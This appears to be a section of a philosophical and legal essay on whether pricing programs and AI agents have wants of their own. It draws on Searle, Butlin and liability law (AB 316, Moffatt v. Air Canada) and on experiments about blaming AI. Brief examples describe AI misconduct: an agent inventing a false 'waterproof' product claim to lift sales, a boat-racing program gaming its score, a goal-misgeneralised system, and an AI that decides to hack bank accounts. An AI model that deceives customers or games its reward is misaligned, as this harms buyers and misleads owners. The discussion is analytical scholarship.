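Representationalism says that a system wants something only if it has an inner state that represents that goal and causes the system to act. For example, a program wants high prices only if something inside it represents high prices and drives its behaviour. Jerry Fodor's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, requires these states to have meaning and causal powers, and to largely follow the generalizations of everyday psychology.

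The language agent meets these conditions easily, because its goal is an English sentence that affects what it does. A learned pricing table seems not to meet them, because each entry is a price to charge after a particular pair of past prices, and no entry represents profit.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, objects that what a system stores may not match what it would do. He imagines Andi, whose brain contains a sentence meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall. But when someone asks her, she guesses three feet, and she is surprised when a zookeeper tells her the truth. Schwitzgebel thinks most of us would deny that she believes giraffes are born six feet tall.

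A programmer might leave the line "goal: keep prices high" in a file that a repricer loads but never uses. Fodor's theory can avoid counting this line as a want because the line has no effect. But the more influence a representationalist requires the line to have, the closer the theory comes to the dispositional view.

Stored goals are also difficult to count. An agent that aims to earn as much as possible presumably also wants fewer product returns and wants its rival not to undercut it, even if neither want is stored in its files. Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists must either assume an implausible number of stored items or draw an arbitrary line between what a system stores and what it could quickly work out.

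In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel complains that representationalists assume too much about how minds are built. But in *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he wrote that he would abandon his view if someone found the inner structure that constitutes a belief. This concession matters for software because engineers can inspect a program more easily than a brain. Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly examine both the inner representations of language models and their dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

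Schwitzgebel has another argument that would still hold after such a discovery. He thinks we attribute attitudes mainly because we care about how others will act and react. A competition authority that found the words "high prices" in a program's files would still need to know whether the program did anything to keep prices high.

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) looks inside a system for something other than a stored goal. She evolved simulated creatures, controlled by at most eight on–off elements, to catch small falling blocks and avoid larger ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced creatures with perfect scores. Six of these 13 had feedback connections, and in the other seven, signals travelled only forwards.

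Albantakis argues that having a goal of one's own requires parts that affect one another and form a unified whole. A chain in which influence runs only forward doesn't meet this requirement. A dispositionalist can reply that equal scores on one task don't show that two creatures would act alike in every situation. If they would act alike in every situation, their wiring seems irrelevant to someone trying to predict or regulate them. But Albantakis is asking whether the goal means anything to the creature itself, and the goal's usefulness to an observer doesn't answer that question.

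### Goals that come from learning

Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a system's goals come from how it learned to act. AlexNet, a program that labels images, learned by receiving the correct label after each guess, and its guesses did not affect which image came next. A reinforcement learner receives a reward and then faces a new situation that its own action helped create, so to do well it has to learn which actions lead to better opportunities later. Butlin thinks this kind of learning gives a system goals, and that AlexNet has none.

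His example of such learning is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q* of the total future reward from taking each action *a* in each situation *s*. After every action, the program adjusts its estimate in the direction of

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount on future rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

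Suppose a program in the two-seller market has γ = 0.9 and assigns a value of 2,400 both to staying at 8 and to undercutting. It has also learned that entering a ten-period price war is worth 2,140. It undercuts and earns 330, so the correction is 330 + 0.9 × 2,140 − 2,400 = −144. The program reduces its estimate for undercutting by some fraction of 144 and now ranks staying at 8 higher. It stays at 8 because its estimate for undercutting now reflects the lower profits of the price war that would follow.

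This account excludes some similar-looking programs. A pricing program might try prices of 6, 7 and 8 and keep whichever earns most, without accounting for how today's price affects the situation tomorrow. Butlin says systems built for such problems are generally not agents. He also excludes programs that only plan with a model supplied by their programmer, because they have not learned anything.

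Language models trained only to predict the next word do not qualify either, but this argument does not rule out models later trained by reinforcement on longer tasks. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that learners that use a model of their environment to look ahead may act for reasons.

On Butlin's account, a reinforcement learner's goal is to get more reward. But *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a trained system may not take its reward function as its goal. Suppose high prices always brought profit while a pricing program was being trained, but customers later become so price-sensitive that a price of 8 earns less than a price of 6. If the program would still do whatever keeps the price at 8, the dispositional view suggests that it wants a high price, while Butlin's account suggests that it is pursuing profit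 badly.

### Frozen programs, local wants and lookup tables

Engineers sometimes stop a program's learning once it performs well enough. Butlin says that such a frozen program still has goals, because its actions still result from the right kind of learning. The dispositional view provides weaker grounds for attributing goals to it. If a rival's price is stuck at 8, a frozen program might stay at 8 indefinitely, while a program that was still learning would discover that 7 earns more. The frozen program would still respond to a rival's price cut, so it keeps part of the pattern.

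Switching off a program's learning is different from falling asleep, though the program's owner might compare the two. A sleeping shopkeeper still wants profit and will pursue it again when she wakes up, but the frozen program misses the opportunity even while running normally. Freezing matters less for a language agent, since new sales reports can change what it does even if the underlying model stays the same.

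*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) locates desire in an organism's reward-learning system. An earlier theory by Arpaly and Schroeder held that wanting something means that this system treats it as a reward when it arrives. Pober says instead that the system must expect the thing to be rewarding. If we extended his theory to software, a frozen program that kept its estimates of future profit might still want profit, but one that kept only a table of prices would not.

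Another difficulty is that a program may keep shoe prices high but not handbag prices. Schwitzgebel describes a similar pattern in belief, which he calls modularized, as when a driver knows exactly when to turn into her driveway but cannot explain it. On Stalnaker's formula, the program could simply want high shoe prices, just as someone can want one particular beer. The test is whether it would keep pursuing high shoe prices when costs changed or a new rival appeared, regardless of what it would do with handbag prices.

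A harder case is a lookup table that lists what a profit-seeking seller would charge after every possible history of prices. On the narrow version, the table wants profit too if its dispositions really match the seller's. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about aliens who eagerly trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. He thinks they value molybdenum more, even if they turn out to be made entirely of balsa wood. But his aliens also have feelings and make plans, so he can accept that they value molybdenum without accepting that the table wants profit.

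Butlin would reject the table because it did not learn from the consequences of its actions. He says the same of a program that learned by copying a reinforcement learner's choices, even if the two always act alike. So on his account a shop could copy a rival's learned pricing policy without copying its goals, and a competition authority that tested both programs would find no difference. Butlin similarly accepts that an exact replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

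A dispositionalist can also doubt that any real table would have all the right outputs. With three prices and two sellers, a table needs about 3.5 billion lines to cover every ten-period history, and none of those lines covers a third seller or a higher wholesale price. Someone could keep adding lines for such cases, but she would have to work out the most profitable price for each one, and it would then be natural to say that she, rather than the table, wanted the profit.

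## The principal-attribution view: the wants belong to the owner

On the principal-attribution view, every trading, pricing and advertising program is like the lookup table. The wants belong to the people behind the program, even if nobody worked out its prices in advance. A shoe company wants profit and uses a pricing program to get it, much as it uses a van to deliver shoes.

The principal-attribution view is simple to apply to the two shops whose prices went up overnight. The first owner wanted a higher price and switched on a feature to get one. The second owner wanted to have the cheapest offer on the page. Nobody at her shop wanted the price to go up, so her repricer didn't want it either.

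### Purposes that tools get from people

The philosophical case comes mostly from John Searle, who distinguished three ways of talking about wants and meanings. A thirsty person wants water whether or not anyone describes her that way, and Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. The sentence "I am thirsty" is also about thirst, but only because English speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A gardener who calls the lawn thirsty is using a metaphor. The lawn behaves as if it wanted water, but Searle does not count this "as-if" intentionality as real.

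Derived and as-if intentionality are easy to confuse. The blogger Murphy (2014) treats them as one thing, while Jafarov (2019), in a doctoral thesis on Searle, lists them separately. The difference matters for a repricer, which has derived intentionality when people give its states a meaning or give it a purpose. The number 49.99 in its memory really is about a price because a shop uses it to set one, and the repricer is for undercutting rivals because its designer and owner gave it that purpose. But nobody gave the second shop's repricer the purpose of raising prices, so "it wants a high price" is only a metaphor.

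Searle had no objection to such metaphors. His examples, which Murphy quotes, include a thermostat that perceives changes in temperature and a carburettor that knows when to enrich the fuel mixture. Quote Project's *John Searle* page reproduces his explanation that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", so we naturally describe them as if they had purposes too. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university teaching notes, applies the idea to a chess computer that seems to want its opponent's bishop, though at most this want derives from its programmers.

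This explanation would be incomplete if running the right program could give a computer wants of its own. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, argued that running a program is never enough to do this. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for answering questions written in Chinese. His answers convince people outside that he understands the language, but he is only matching shapes. In a pricing version, the man would receive numbers on slips of paper and look up a reply to each in a table. A shop outside would use his replies as shoe prices and make a good profit. The man would run the whole program without knowing the shop exists, so on Searle's argument, running it cannot by itself make something want profit.

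Critics replied that the man is only one part of the room, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand a word. This is unlikely to persuade Dennett, who would want to know whether assuming a desire for profit predicts the prices that come out of the room, and that doesn't depend on what the man knows.

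Dennett also argued that people's purposes are just as derived as a machine's. He imagined someone who has his body frozen until 2401 and builds a robot to protect it. For centuries the robot has to find energy and avoid danger without instructions, yet on Searle's account all its goals derive from the sleeper's. Dennett pointed out that natural selection built us, in a similar sense, to protect and copy our genes. If our goals are real despite their origin, the robot's could be too.

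A defender of Searle can answer that a shop owner has purposes to pass on, whereas natural selection does not. But a new employee gets most of her work goals from her boss, and they become hers too. So it isn't enough to show that a program's purpose came from its owner. The principal-attribution view also needs a reason, Searle's or another, to think that a program cannot have goals of its own.

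Searle later applied his position to fears about AI. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he thought we need not worry about superintelligent computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". But a program without intentions can still do a lot of damage, and someone has to be held responsible for the damage.

### Judging the people who use the program

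Many laws make liability depend on what someone intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that if programs have no intentions, a firm might escape those laws by giving a job to a program instead of an employee. They propose closing this gap by holding the people behind the program to objective standards of conduct.

A court applying a subjective standard has to find out what a person actually knew, believed or wanted. Under an objective standard, it compares what she did with what a reasonable person would have done in her place, regardless of her state of mind.

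Suppose a shop tells a language-model agent to earn as much as possible this quarter. The agent notices that waterproof shoes sell well and adds the word "waterproof" to a product page, although the shoes leak. If liability requires an intention to deceive, the case is difficult, because the owner never saw the page and it is disputed whether the agent can want or intend anything. An objective standard avoids both problems, because the court only has to decide whether a reasonable seller would have checked the agent's changes. If checking costs 200 a month and prevents a one-in-ten monthly chance of a false claim that costs customers 5,000, a reasonable seller would check, because the expected loss of 500 is more than twice the cost of checking. Ayres and Balkin compare careless design of AI to defective product design, where courts weigh risk against usefulness in a similar way.

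Courts already have two ways to decide cases without knowing what someone actually intended. One is to ascribe an intention. If someone knows that an act is substantially certain to injure another person and does it anyway, courts treat her as having intended the injury. The other is to ignore intentions and apply an outside standard, as when courts read a contract the way a reasonable person would have understood it. Ayres and Balkin want the law to do both with AI. Courts would presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They would also require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the programs, even where a human who did what the program did would be liable only for acting knowingly or on purpose. A firm that replaces a financial adviser with a program would still owe its clients the adviser's high duty of care.

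They think the best reason for subjective standards is to protect liberty. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without this rule, people might keep quiet about true and important matters for fear of a lawsuit. This reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't fear lawsuits.

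Its owner has both, however, and a strict enough rule could persuade her to give up a useful program. Ayres and Balkin accept that the law should not discourage useful innovation, and they think a duty of reasonable care is flexible enough to avoid doing so. They point to a bill on financial AI that two US senators introduced in December 2023 but Congress did not pass. The bill would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind for violations of securities law involving AI, but spared anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

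Ayres and Balkin assert without argument that AI programs ("at least the ones we currently have") don't have intentions the way humans do. Their proposal doesn't depend on this, since employers are liable for much of what their employees do at work even though employees plainly have wants of their own.

### Three rules that embody the view

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a text that countries can copy into their own law, and it has no force until they do. UNCITRAL (2025) published the Model Law with a guide that lists automated pricing, algorithmic trading and programmatic advertising among the existing uses of automated systems.

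Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, each action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and she can't disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. The guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". This applies even if the user didn't know about the system's individual operations, and nobody has to establish what she was thinking.

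If a pricing program offers a $50 pair of shoes for 50 cents, the offer counts as the shop's. But under Article 8, an optional provision, a customer can't rely on the offer if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it. A bargain hunter who orders 300 pairs probably couldn't rely on the offer.

The drafters considered adding a rule about what a user intends or knows when her program acts alone. One suggestion was to look at how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which someone put it to use. They left this to judges. The Model Law therefore settles whose action it was but not who wanted it, and leaves liability to other laws.

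A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result without any special rule. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, a policy correctly described on another page of the site, and it refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

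Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, quotes a news report that attributes the phrase to the airline, but it was the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument.

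The tribunal considered only whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and found that it had not. Nobody had to show that the airline wanted to mislead Moffatt. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which had focused on pre-programmed tools.

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Industry groups had worried that the bill would also bar evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault, but the final text allows all three. The owner of the leaking-shoe shop could not defend herself by saying that the agent acted alone, though she could still argue that no careful seller would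 have foreseen what it did.

The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had successfully used the defence that the bill removed. The bill's main effect may be to state the principle that AI systems are "tools used by human beings", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) describes them.

### How a company can want anything

The owner of a pricing program is usually a company, which has no brain. If Searle is right that human wants come from the causal powers of brains, then a company's wants are either the wants of the people in it or another metaphor.

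In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue instead that an organisation can have beliefs and goals that differ from its members'. Suppose three directors agree that their company should buy a pricing program only if it is both legal and profitable.

| | Is it legal? | Is it profitable? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
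| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on all three questions, the company's positions contradict each other. The directors can avoid this by voting only on legality and profit and letting those two results decide whether to buy the program. The company then buys it, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. On List and Pettit's account, a company that keeps its positions consistent in a way like this, and acts on them, is an agent with goals of its own.

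If the right organisation is enough for a company to have wants, then the pricing program has an owner that can want things. But the company has no brain or feelings of its own, so the principal-attribution view can't deny wants to the company's software just because the software lacks them too. Someone who sticks with Searle avoids this problem but has to find people whose wants explain what the company does. That is hard in the directors' case, because most of them opposed buying the program.

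Ayres and Balkin note that the law often has to deal with companies and associations that have no single human intention, or no intention at all, and that it sometimes ascribes one to them. This works well enough for assigning responsibility. But if a company's intention is a legal fiction, attributing a program's wants to the company that owns it doesn't trace them to anyone's mind.

There may still be a practical reason to treat companies and programs differently. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that legal persons from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers have always acted through human officeholders. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace those people. An AI agent sometimes acts with no identifiable human in that position. This difference affects how the law can enforce its rules, but it doesn't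 settle whether companies or programs really want anything.

### Designers, deployers and customers

The word "owner" can also refer to several parties with different aims. The software company behind a repricer wants subscriptions, the shop that uses it wants profit, and the marketplace that hosts the shop may want low prices to attract customers. Two shops can also run identical copies of the program for different purposes, one to clear old stock and the other to earn as much as possible per item. On the principal-attribution view, the two copies serve different wants even if they always set the same price.

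UNCITRAL's guide selects whichever of these people has the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The shop owner would often qualify even if a software company runs the program for her, because she chose the strategy and the price limits and keeps the profit. The guide does not prevent her from making a separate claim against that company.

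California's rule applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it doesn't require choosing among them. Ayres and Balkin divide responsibility by role. If one company trains a language model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, what each owes an injured person depends on what it contributed. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate the question of who answers for an AI system's conduct from whether the system is a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, their candidates for who answers include developers, deployers, integrators (who build AI into other products) and users.

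It's less clear that several firms can share a want than that they can share a bill. If the software company hopes that prices will rise and the shop owner only hopes to empty her stockroom, they have no want in common. A defender of the view can reply that the program serves two parties with different wants, but then the question of what the program wants has no single answer. The problem gets worse when a platform bids on behalf of competing advertisers in its own auctions.

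### An owner who asked only for profit

The main objection is that owners often don't want what their programs do. The shop owner asked for profit and never said or thought anything about waterproofing. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a program trained to score points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to drive in circles, crash into other boats and catch fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. The committee accepts that AI tools will do some things that the owner doesn't want and that can't be traced to a human design choice.

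One reply is that a general intention includes the means of carrying it out. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to take the fastest route wants the driver to take that route, even if she couldn't name a street on it. Similarly, if a price of 8 earns the most, an owner who asks for whichever price earns the most wants 8, in a sense. This is convincing when the owner wouldn't care how the program arrived at that price.

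This view is less convincing for the false claim about the shoes. An honest owner would be appalled by it, so her request presumably had an unspoken condition that the agent not lie. If the agent has no wants except hers, then nobody wanted the lie, although the agent changed the page in a way that raised sales. The same difficulty applies to Harrington's two managers, who had never thought of a reward–punishment scheme.

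Whether a want is attributed to the owner can depend on what she knows. If she has watched the agent invent product claims every week and leaves it running, a court could treat her as having wanted the next one, because she knew it was almost certain to come. This reasoning doesn't apply to the first invented claim if she had no reason to expect it.

Another reply is that the owner is responsible whatever she wanted, because she put the agent to work, kept the profit and was in the best position to check. This is Ayres and Balkin's approach, and some rules go further. The Assembly committee notes that owners of dangerous animals can be liable even if they took every reasonable precaution. But making a dog's owner pay for a bite doesn't imply that she wanted the dog to bite, or that the dog didn't want to. Liability on these grounds therefore protects the shop's customers, but relying on it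 means abandoning the claim that the program's wants are the owner's.

Other legal scholars don't think the law has to look past the program to its owner. Gervais and Nay would weigh a set of factors and treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. They would not give AI systems rights or moral standing. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe AI agents as a new type of actor and propose designing them to obey human laws. Under that proposal, the shop's agent would be designed to refuse to make the false claim even if its owner asked for it.

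### Levine on calculators and agents

Levine's contrast between calculators and AI agents counts against the principal-attribution view. Someone who enters 7 × 8 into a calculator has specified everything except the arithmetic, and her goal is enough to explain why 56 appears.

An AI agent that books flights has to choose among airlines, dates and fares, and may have to find another way to book if a payment fails. If it books the wrong flight, its operator's goal doesn't explain the result, because she wanted a different flight. The explanation may instead be something about the agent, for example that it was looking for the lowest fare or misunderstood where she was going.

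The same point applies to beliefs, as Levine's example of a delivery drone shows. The same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, and the difference may lie entirely in who sent it, which fits the principal-attribution view. But if the drone's map labels a highway as the delivery address, it will put the pizza down in traffic. The pizzeria's owner knows that the place is a highway, so explaining where the pizza landed requires combining her goal with a belief she doesn't hold.

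A defender of this view can say that the goal belongs to the owner and only the faulty map belongs to the drone. This is harder to argue in the Hugging Face incident, where the goal came from another AI agent. The defender can trace the causes back to the people who started the first agent, but those people may not have wanted the hack. Attributing the goal to the designers has a similar weakness, since a trained system may not pursue the reward they chose.

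Levine claims only that treating AI agents as having goals is an increasingly useful way to describe and predict them. Searle's followers can accept this and say that the agents merely behave as if they had goals. Levine thinks the reluctance to see minds in machines deserves a proper answer, and that a mathematical answer would need definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to make both measurable. His examples are still awkward for the principal-attribution view, which is supposed to explain what programs do by what their owners want.

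By this test, the shoe repricer belongs with the calculator, since its owner's instructions explain every price. The learned pricing program is closer to the flight-booking agent. It keeps its price at 8 because of its own estimate of what a price war would cost, and its owner may never have considered one.

Levine also worries that the goals of companies that own such programs may drift once AI agents do most of the work. He argues that large institutions stay roughly in line with human interests partly because they are made of humans. If AI agents did most of a company's work, tracing a pricing program's wants to that company would lead mostly to other programs.

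## How people come to see agents in machines and markets

Levine wants a proper answer to people's reluctance to see minds in machines, but psychologists have mostly studied how readily people see wants in gadgets, stock indices and even moving shapes. If people do this regardless of what the thing is like, saying "the algorithm wants high prices" may reflect this habit more than anything about the algorithm.

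### Triangles, leopards and gadgets

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a box with a door and go in and out of it. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living things, nearly always people, and many told a story in which the large triangle bullies the small one and chases the disc.

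The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film wanted nothing. Agents did produce the movements, since Heider and Simmel moved cut-outs between frames, but neither researcher wanted to catch a disc.

The psychologist Justin Barrett proposed an evolutionary explanation for this habit around 2000. Someone who hears a rustle in the grass can make two mistakes. She can run from the wind, which costs a little effort, or ignore a leopard, which may cost her life. Barrett suggested that people therefore have a "hyperactive agent detection device", a mental mechanism that would rather raise a false alarm than miss an agent. If *p* is the probability that the noise is a leopard, running is worthwhile when

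*p* × (cost of ignoring a leopard) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a needless run)

If ignoring a leopard is 99 times as bad as a needless run, she should run whenever *p* is above 1 in 100. Near that threshold, almost all her alarms would be false, but running would still be the right policy. She could run while thinking that the noise was probably the wind, though. The difference in harm explains why she acts as if there were a leopard, but her believing in one would need another explanation.

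Barrett's proposal has not held up well in tests. It predicts more false alarms when people feel threatened. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The Boundary Conditions of the Hypersensitive Agency Detection Device*, used frightening pictures, music and virtual reality to make people feel threatened, then had them look or listen for agents in ambiguous displays and noise. Across six experiments, the threats did not increase false alarms, and participants generally leaned towards saying that no agent was there.

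Barrett's proposal is about detecting agents that aren't there, whereas everyone agrees that a pricing program exists and the dispute is about what it is like. Waytz and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, studied the more relevant question of when people attribute minds to machines in front of them. The more often people's computers malfunctioned, the more they said the computer seemed to have its own beliefs and desires. People also saw more of a mind in gadgets that the experimenters described as unpredictable, and paying people to predict a thing's behaviour had a similar effect.

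According to Waytz and colleagues, people see minds in things because they want to understand and control their surroundings, and a mind readily explains behaviour they can't otherwise account for. The review *Causes and Consequences of Mind Perception* (Waytz, Gray and colleagues, 2010) adds that people fall back on explaining things by their purpose when they are too busy to think of a better explanation. For example, adults under mental strain are more likely to accept that the sun radiates in order to nurture life.

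Dennett defends the intentional stance as a useful way to predict, and thinks it is most valuable for systems too complex to predict from their design. People would attribute minds to these systems anyway, which complicates his defence. In the last of their studies, Waytz and colleagues found that thinking of something in human terms made it seem more predictable. But Dennett's defence depends on the predictions coming true, and feeling that you understand a system doesn't show that they will.

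### Markets that climb and fall

Stock market commentary provides a test, because an index such as the Nasdaq has no mind and its later movements are on record. Commentators say that an index "fought its way upward" or "dropped off a cliff". Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the Market*, call the first an agent metaphor, because it describes a price movement as an action, and the second an object metaphor. They studied indices rather than single stocks because "Apple picked up its pace" might refer to Apple's staff, but nobody thinks the employees of hundreds of firms move the Nasdaq together.

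Researchers collected 1,454 descriptions of three major indices from a CNBC evening programme in the first half of 2000. Of these, 569 used agent metaphors and 433 used object metaphors. Agent metaphors made up a larger share of the commentary when an index had risen, and object metaphors when it had fallen, though the correlations with the day's gain were modest (0.27 for agent metaphors and −0.33 for object metaphors). The same pattern appeared in broadcasts from the following winter, after the market had declined. On days of steady decline, 31 per cent of descriptions said an index "fell". On days of steady rise, 12 per cent said it "jumped" and 10 per cent said it "climbed".

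Steady movements generally produced a sharper contrast than jagged ones, although this was less consistent in the second set of broadcasts. Morris and colleagues think the reason is that things that move steadily upwards in nature are often alive, like a bird taking off, while things that move steadily downwards often aren't. It is harder to tell from a jagged path whether something is alive, since a leaf in the wind also rises and falls.

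Morris and colleagues asked 70 Stanford students to describe charts aloud, to test whether commentators describe rising markets more vividly simply because they like them. Some students were told that the charts showed the Nasdaq, on which local jobs depended, and others that they showed a California energy index, where a rise meant shortages and blackouts. Both groups described rises as more like actions than falls, and it made no difference whether a rise was good news. The rising charts were close to mirror images of the falling ones, so the direction of the line was enough to change how much agency people saw in it.

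If this habit extends to shoe prices, people will see a program that raises its price as striving for something and one that cuts its price as being dragged down by the market. The second impression would be misleading in a reward–punishment scheme, because the cut keeps the rival's price high.

Agent metaphors also affect what investors expect. In another experiment, students at Cornell saw six days of Nasdaq prices, three rising and three falling, each with a short comment from a supposed analyst. They predicted the next day's closing level on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). The paper reports 64 students, but its statistics imply about 108. Morris and colleagues measured how much higher the forecasts were after rising days than after falling days.

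| Analyst's comment | Gap when students saw a chart | Gap when students saw a table of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphor | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphor | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphor | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Among students shown a chart, those who read that the index had "climbed" expected the trend to continue much more than the others did. They may reasonably have taken the lively verb as a sign of the analyst's confidence. Morris and colleagues object that students shown a table would then have reacted in the same way. That objection is open to doubt, because the difference between charts and tables was not statistically reliable for the students' own forecasts, and because the metaphor seems to have worked mainly by changing what students thought the analyst expected.

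Either way, the students had no good reason to expect the trend to continue, because one day's movement in an index is almost no help in predicting the next day's. Assuming that the index wants to rise makes predictions worse, so the index fails Dennett's test. The assumption would work better if one large fund had been buying all day and planned to keep buying the next day, but then the real want behind the rise would be the fund's.

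### Blaming the algorithm, its maker or the firm

Blame is a less direct sign of what people think a program wants, but it has practical consequences. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human specialist rated them lower than men in the first stage of hiring. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice (59 versus 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage.

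Since 59 is well above zero, people evidently thought an algorithm could have some motive. They also seemed to attribute its makers' motives to it. When the story said the program came from a company known for treating women badly, participants saw as much prejudice in it as in a human and were just as outraged. When it came from a company founded by women that paid men and women equally, ratings of both prejudice and outrage dropped. This looks like an everyday version of the principal-attribution view, although Bigman and colleagues note that participants may simply have disliked the first company and judged everything about it more harshly.

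The finding about motives is not settled. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people. Participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing.

Hiring software ranks candidates for someone else to interview, whereas an AI agent can carry out a whole plan. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. Each of three groups of about 50 people read a different version of the story and rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

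| What the user asked for | What the AI decided for itself | Blame on user | Blame on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | Nothing | 87 | 47 |
| Money | To hack bank accounts | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | To seek power, and to hack accounts to get it | 49 | 73 |

The middle row presents the same problem as the case of the shop owner who asked only for profit. People put most of the blame on the AI but still blamed the user a good deal. But people are harder on a human in the AI's position. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the banks, blame on the human averaged 94.

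In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants gave the developer about as large a causal role as the AI. They lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. This suggests that customers would think better of the shop owner if they heard that the software company had been careless, even though she had done nothing differently.

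When a story includes the company behind an AI, readers tend to blame the company most. In *Agentive Linguistic Framing Affects Responsibility Assignments toward AIs and Their Creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. The students rated responsibility from 1 to 100, with averages of about 71 for the company, 49 for the AI and 42 for the patients. Students with less experience of AI held the AI more responsible, which fits the finding that people attribute minds to machines they don't understand.

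### Whether a program's wants excuse its owner

A firm might hope that customers who believe its program has wants of its own will blame the program instead of the firm. Joo tested this in *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*. In one experiment, some participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Others read the same story about "Tony", an AI that could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Participants divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, its management team, the company and the government. Those who read about Tony assigned more to the AI and less to the company, though both differences only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance.

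When shares of blame must add up to 100, more blame for the AI means less for somebody else. In another of Joo's experiments, participants rated each party separately. They again blamed an AI described as having a dog and a favourite film more than a nameless one, but they did not blame the company, the programmers or the government significantly less.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that the more people blamed an autonomous machine, the less they blamed the human, and vice versa. But people can shift blame to a machine because it broke a rule, without first deciding that it wanted anything. Experiments that change only how a story describes the machine are more informative here, and their effects are small or absent.

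In one version of Petersen and Almor's story, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice and "made an error". In another, the company had designed it to give advice and it generated a bad recommendation. Average responsibility for the company was 72 in the first version and 69 in the second, so describing the AI as an agent did not lower it. But in a statistical model that also accounted for experience with AI, the company received less blame in the first version, mostly from students who knew more about AI. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* found no significant effect of describing an AI medical adviser in human rather than mechanical terms.

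Bigman and colleagues told some participants that a hiring algorithm "thinks about what it wants" in a candidate, and told others that it was a tool. The first group saw more prejudice in the algorithm (60 versus 46), but both groups were equally outraged at the discrimination (about 52).

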